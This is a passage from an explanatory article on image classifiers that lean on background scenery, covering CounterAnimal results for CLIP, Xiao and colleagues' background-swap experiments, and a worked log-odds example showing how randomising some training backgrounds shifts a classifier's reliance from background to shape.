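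*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that the background can't be the only cause of this drop. This is a reasonable objection because the two sets contain different photographs. A polar bear on grass may also be dirtier, farther away or in a different pose than one on snow. CounterAnimal shows that web-scale training hasn't made CLIP equally reliable in both settings. Measuring how much of the difference the background causes would require testing the same animal on both backgrounds.

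Scale seems to help, mostly by improving recognition of the object. These results don't show that it stops models from associating objects with scenery. Recent models trained on captions still had background gaps of 11 or 12 points.

### Keeping the context without letting it decide

Removing all influence of the background would be a mistake for most uses. Xiao and colleagues compared each original photograph with the same object on a random background. For 35% of the photographs, the ordinarily trained network was right on the original and wrong on the composite. The original background seems to have misled the network in only about 3%, where it answered with the background's class and got the object right once the background had changed. The 35% overstates how often context is useful, because some of those errors come from damage done by pasting or from conflict with the new background.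 Still, on ordinary photographs the background helps far more often than it hurts.

A compromise is to swap the backgrounds of only some training pictures. In the earlier example of cows and camels, the background was right 95% of the time and the animal's shape 90%, so the best rule followed the background whenever they disagreed. Now suppose we give a third of the training pictures a background chosen at random from grass and sand. The background is then right in

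(2/3 × 0.95) + (1/3 × 0.50) = 0.80

of the pictures. Its log-odds fall from 2.94 to 1.39, below the 2.20 for shape. The best rule now follows the shape when a cow stands on sand. But if the animal is so blurred that its shape is right only 60% of the time, the log-odds for shape are 0.41 and the background still decides. On ordinary photographs, that gives the right answer for 95% of the blurred animals instead of 60%.

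Real networks may need more swapping than this, because the experiments with a planted pixel found that a network can rely on an easy cue more than the best rule would. A network might also learn to spot pasted edges and ignore the background only in the composites. Finding the right proportion would therefore require testing on real photographs, with separate scores for clear and blurred animals in usual and unusual places.
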